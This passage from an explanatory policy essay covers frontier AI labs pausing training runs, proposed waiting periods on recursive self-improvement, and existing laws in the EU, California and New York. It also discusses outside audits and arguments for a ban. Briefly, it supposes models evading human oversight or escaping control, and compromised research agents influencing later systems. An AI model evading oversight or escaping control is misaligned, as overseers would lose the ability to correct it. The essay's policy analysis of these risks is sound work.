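| OpenAI | Work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements | From August until the work complied | Astra's possible Critical rating in cybersecurity |
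| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy | Two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face and Astra's abilities |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic | The first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Time to improve security and alignment |
| Anthropic | General release of some new frontier models | Until it gets better at detecting misuse | Misuse |

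OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the Hugging Face attack and Astra's test results made stronger safeguards more urgent. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, told reporters that researchers could not continue their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that many projects related to Astra and cybersecurity were still on hold in mid-August.

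Anthropic says that no incident led to its November delay. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 Anthropic staff are moving to safety work. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (WPXI) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He has promised to extend it if progress on safety is not good enough by January.

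These cases show that a large developer can stop an important training run for weeks and survive commercially. They are weaker evidence that thresholds for self-improvement change what companies do. Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus of 26 October, two weeks before deciding that it had met its threshold. The attack on Hugging Face and the rating that worried OpenAI in August both concerned security rather than self-improvement.

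Outsiders also have trouble checking such pauses. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or will see when training starts. It accepts that the company probably did move the date, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic launched new models shortly before it sold shares to the public, so customers could see little effect from the delay. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's announcement, but this doesn't show that investors approved of the pause, because funds that track a major share index also had to buy the stock that day.

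Each company in the table chose when to stop and when to start again. A joint pause is harder because it needs every important developer to agree. If five companies each had an 80 per cent chance of keeping to a voluntary pause, and decided independently, the chance of all five keeping to it would be about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). In practice, companies watch one another. This could make the pause more likely to last, because a company may hold back if others do, or less likely, because one defection could end the pause for everyone.

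Rivals' responses show the current incentives. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's delay with Google's release of four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. In September, Google executive Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

### A waiting period for new models

Amodei wants to solve this problem with a law that imposes the same delay on every leading American developer. His first essay on the subject, in September 2026, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists what he now wants in legislation: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, auditors with the same access as employees,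 a limit on the speed of self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. To slow frontier development, governments would block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match.

The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new frontier model to build its successors. A qualified agency could extend it. Anthropic's own version lasts 14 days and exempts safety work. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would keep the loop from accelerating out of control and give people time to study each model.

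The time lost by waiting depends on how much the new model would speed up research. Suppose research would go 1.2 times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In a 90-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken 75 days with the new one, so they lose 15 days. If the new model would double their speed, they lose 45. The stronger self-improvement is, the more the rule slows it. With a 14-day wait, researchers would lose about two days in the first case and seven in the second.

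If each generation has to help build the next, a 90-day wait also limits a company to about four generations a year, however fast its models work. A 14-day wait would allow about 26. But the limit applies only to models that count as new. A developer could keep improving the scaffold around an older model, or make a series of small changes and claim that none of them advances the frontier. And if safety research is exempt, someone has to judge whether a project that improves both safety and ability qualifies. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic currently makes that judgment itself.

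Freedom Bunker quotes the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam as arguing that Amodei explains how to align AI but not the officials who would have the power to stop it. Le Pogam also thinks that large companies would help write the rules and use them to keep out smaller competitors. A rule that covers only the most advanced models wouldn't directly burden most start-ups, which partly answers his objection about competition. His objection about officials is a reason to give the agency narrow powers and let courts review its decisions, but it doesn't justify leaving those decisions to the companies.

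### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main laws on frontier AI in the European Union, California and New York mostly require developers to assess risks and report incidents, and do not limit self-improvement.

| Measure | Limit on self-improvement | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | None | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents |
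| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) | None | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents and summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | None | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents |
| White House accord of September 2026 | None that anyone can enforce | Voluntary promises on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |

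The European rules come closest to addressing AI self-improvement directly. The AI Act's preamble lists models that train other models as a possible source of systemic risk. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice, under which they must consider whether a model can automate AI research and then judge whether the risk is acceptable. A company that assessed the risk and applied suitable safeguards could satisfy these rules even if its models did most of its research.

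California's law matters because it covers models that developers use internally, and much of self-improvement would happen before a model's release. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks. But they don't have to report how much of their research AI does. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the $81 billion Anthropic raised by selling shares.

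The law also makes a developer follow its own published framework, which turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic's policy with persuading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones, and lawmakers in California and New York later adopted the idea. But enforcement gives companies a reason to promise less in the framework that binds them. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, objects that it contains no binding provisions on models the company uses internally, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

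A federal law could replace these state rules with stronger or weaker ones. Calvin also criticises a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in his view, made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. In reply, Amodei pointed to decisions that had cost his company money or slowed it down, including its support for California's law and the delay of Mythos. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* notes that Amodei's November essay presents its five elements as a minimum and opposes a broad override of state law. ETV Bharat reports that President Trump's administration currently encourages AI companies to police themselves on safety.

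### Secrecy and outside checks

Enforcing a limit on the pace of research requires evidence about that pace, and most of the evidence is inside the companies. METR's study of Anthropic showed how hard this evidence is to share. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and whether the report's conclusions depended on it. Many of the conclusions did, and METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "more than we consider ideal".

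Anthropic said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster. The second reason deserves some weight, even from people who distrust the company. If a report explained which uses of AI had doubled the pace of research, rivals could copy them, and the report would speed up the research it was meant to monitor. But any company could use the same argument to withhold the evidence that would show whether it had crossed a threshold.

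An inspector could see the evidence without publishing it. METR's review of the August risk report shows that this can work, since it used the private version to establish that the public one understated the acceleration. A government agency could receive the full findings in confidence, as California already does with summaries of internal risks. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress demand METR's full report. Unlike METR, which needed Anthropic's consent, a public body could have the legal power to enter a company and order it to stop.

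In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) identify three things that no company reports systematically: how much of its research AI does, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, and how much of its models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. They look for policies that would work well whether self-improvement is fast or slow. Reporting these three quantities would fit that aim, because it would burden companies much less than a pause and give governments earlier warning.

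The first two figures would reveal little about a company's methods, and Anthropic already publishes an estimate of the first. Ideas are more sensitive and harder to count, as the interviews with OpenAI's researchers showed. Companies would also need common definitions, or one could report a low share by counting only work that no human had touched. Sarma and colleagues add that AI research agents already have insider access to code, data and models, so someone who compromised such an agent could influence later systems. Inspectors would therefore need to check what the agents can change as well as how much work they do.

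### Rivals, China and the case for a ban

Some people want governments to ban self-improving AI instead of slowing it. Ro Khanna's planned bill would ban it in the United States, at least for a time, and the draft treaty on superintelligence would restrict AI research internationally. Mowshowitz argues that the recent acceleration could lead to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year if it continued, and that careful management by companies would probably not prevent disaster. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, the researcher Tom Davidson makes the narrower argument that developers most need to go slowly when the most extreme risks appear, and that automated research would shorten that period.

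A ban has an advantage over a waiting period if a single generation of AI could be dangerous enough to escape control, because a delay before building the next one would come too late. Under a ban, regulators also wouldn't have to decide what pace of improvement is too fast, though they would still have to define self-improvement.

Amodei calls full RSI, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement, dangerous and ill-advised for any company. But he considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can make it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The first reason is an argument against stopping unilaterally. It is a weaker argument against a ban that other countries also observed and could verify,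 so much of the disagreement is about whether such an agreement is possible.

Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. If the lead shrinks by a day for each day of delay, a six-week delay would use up between 12 and 23 per cent of it, and an indefinite ban in the United States alone would eventually use up all of it. The lead would shrink more slowly if Chinese developers depend on learning from American models, and more quickly if they are improving faster than this assumes.

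Amodei wants Congress to pass three bills that would tighten controls on chips and chip-making equipment, to protect the lead while American companies slow down. He also wants to block China's remote access to data centres and stop its developers from training models on the outputs of American models. These measures could let American companies wait longer, but they would not bind Chinese developers to the same speed limit. China would have less reason to accept a limit if the United States presented it as a way to stay ahead.
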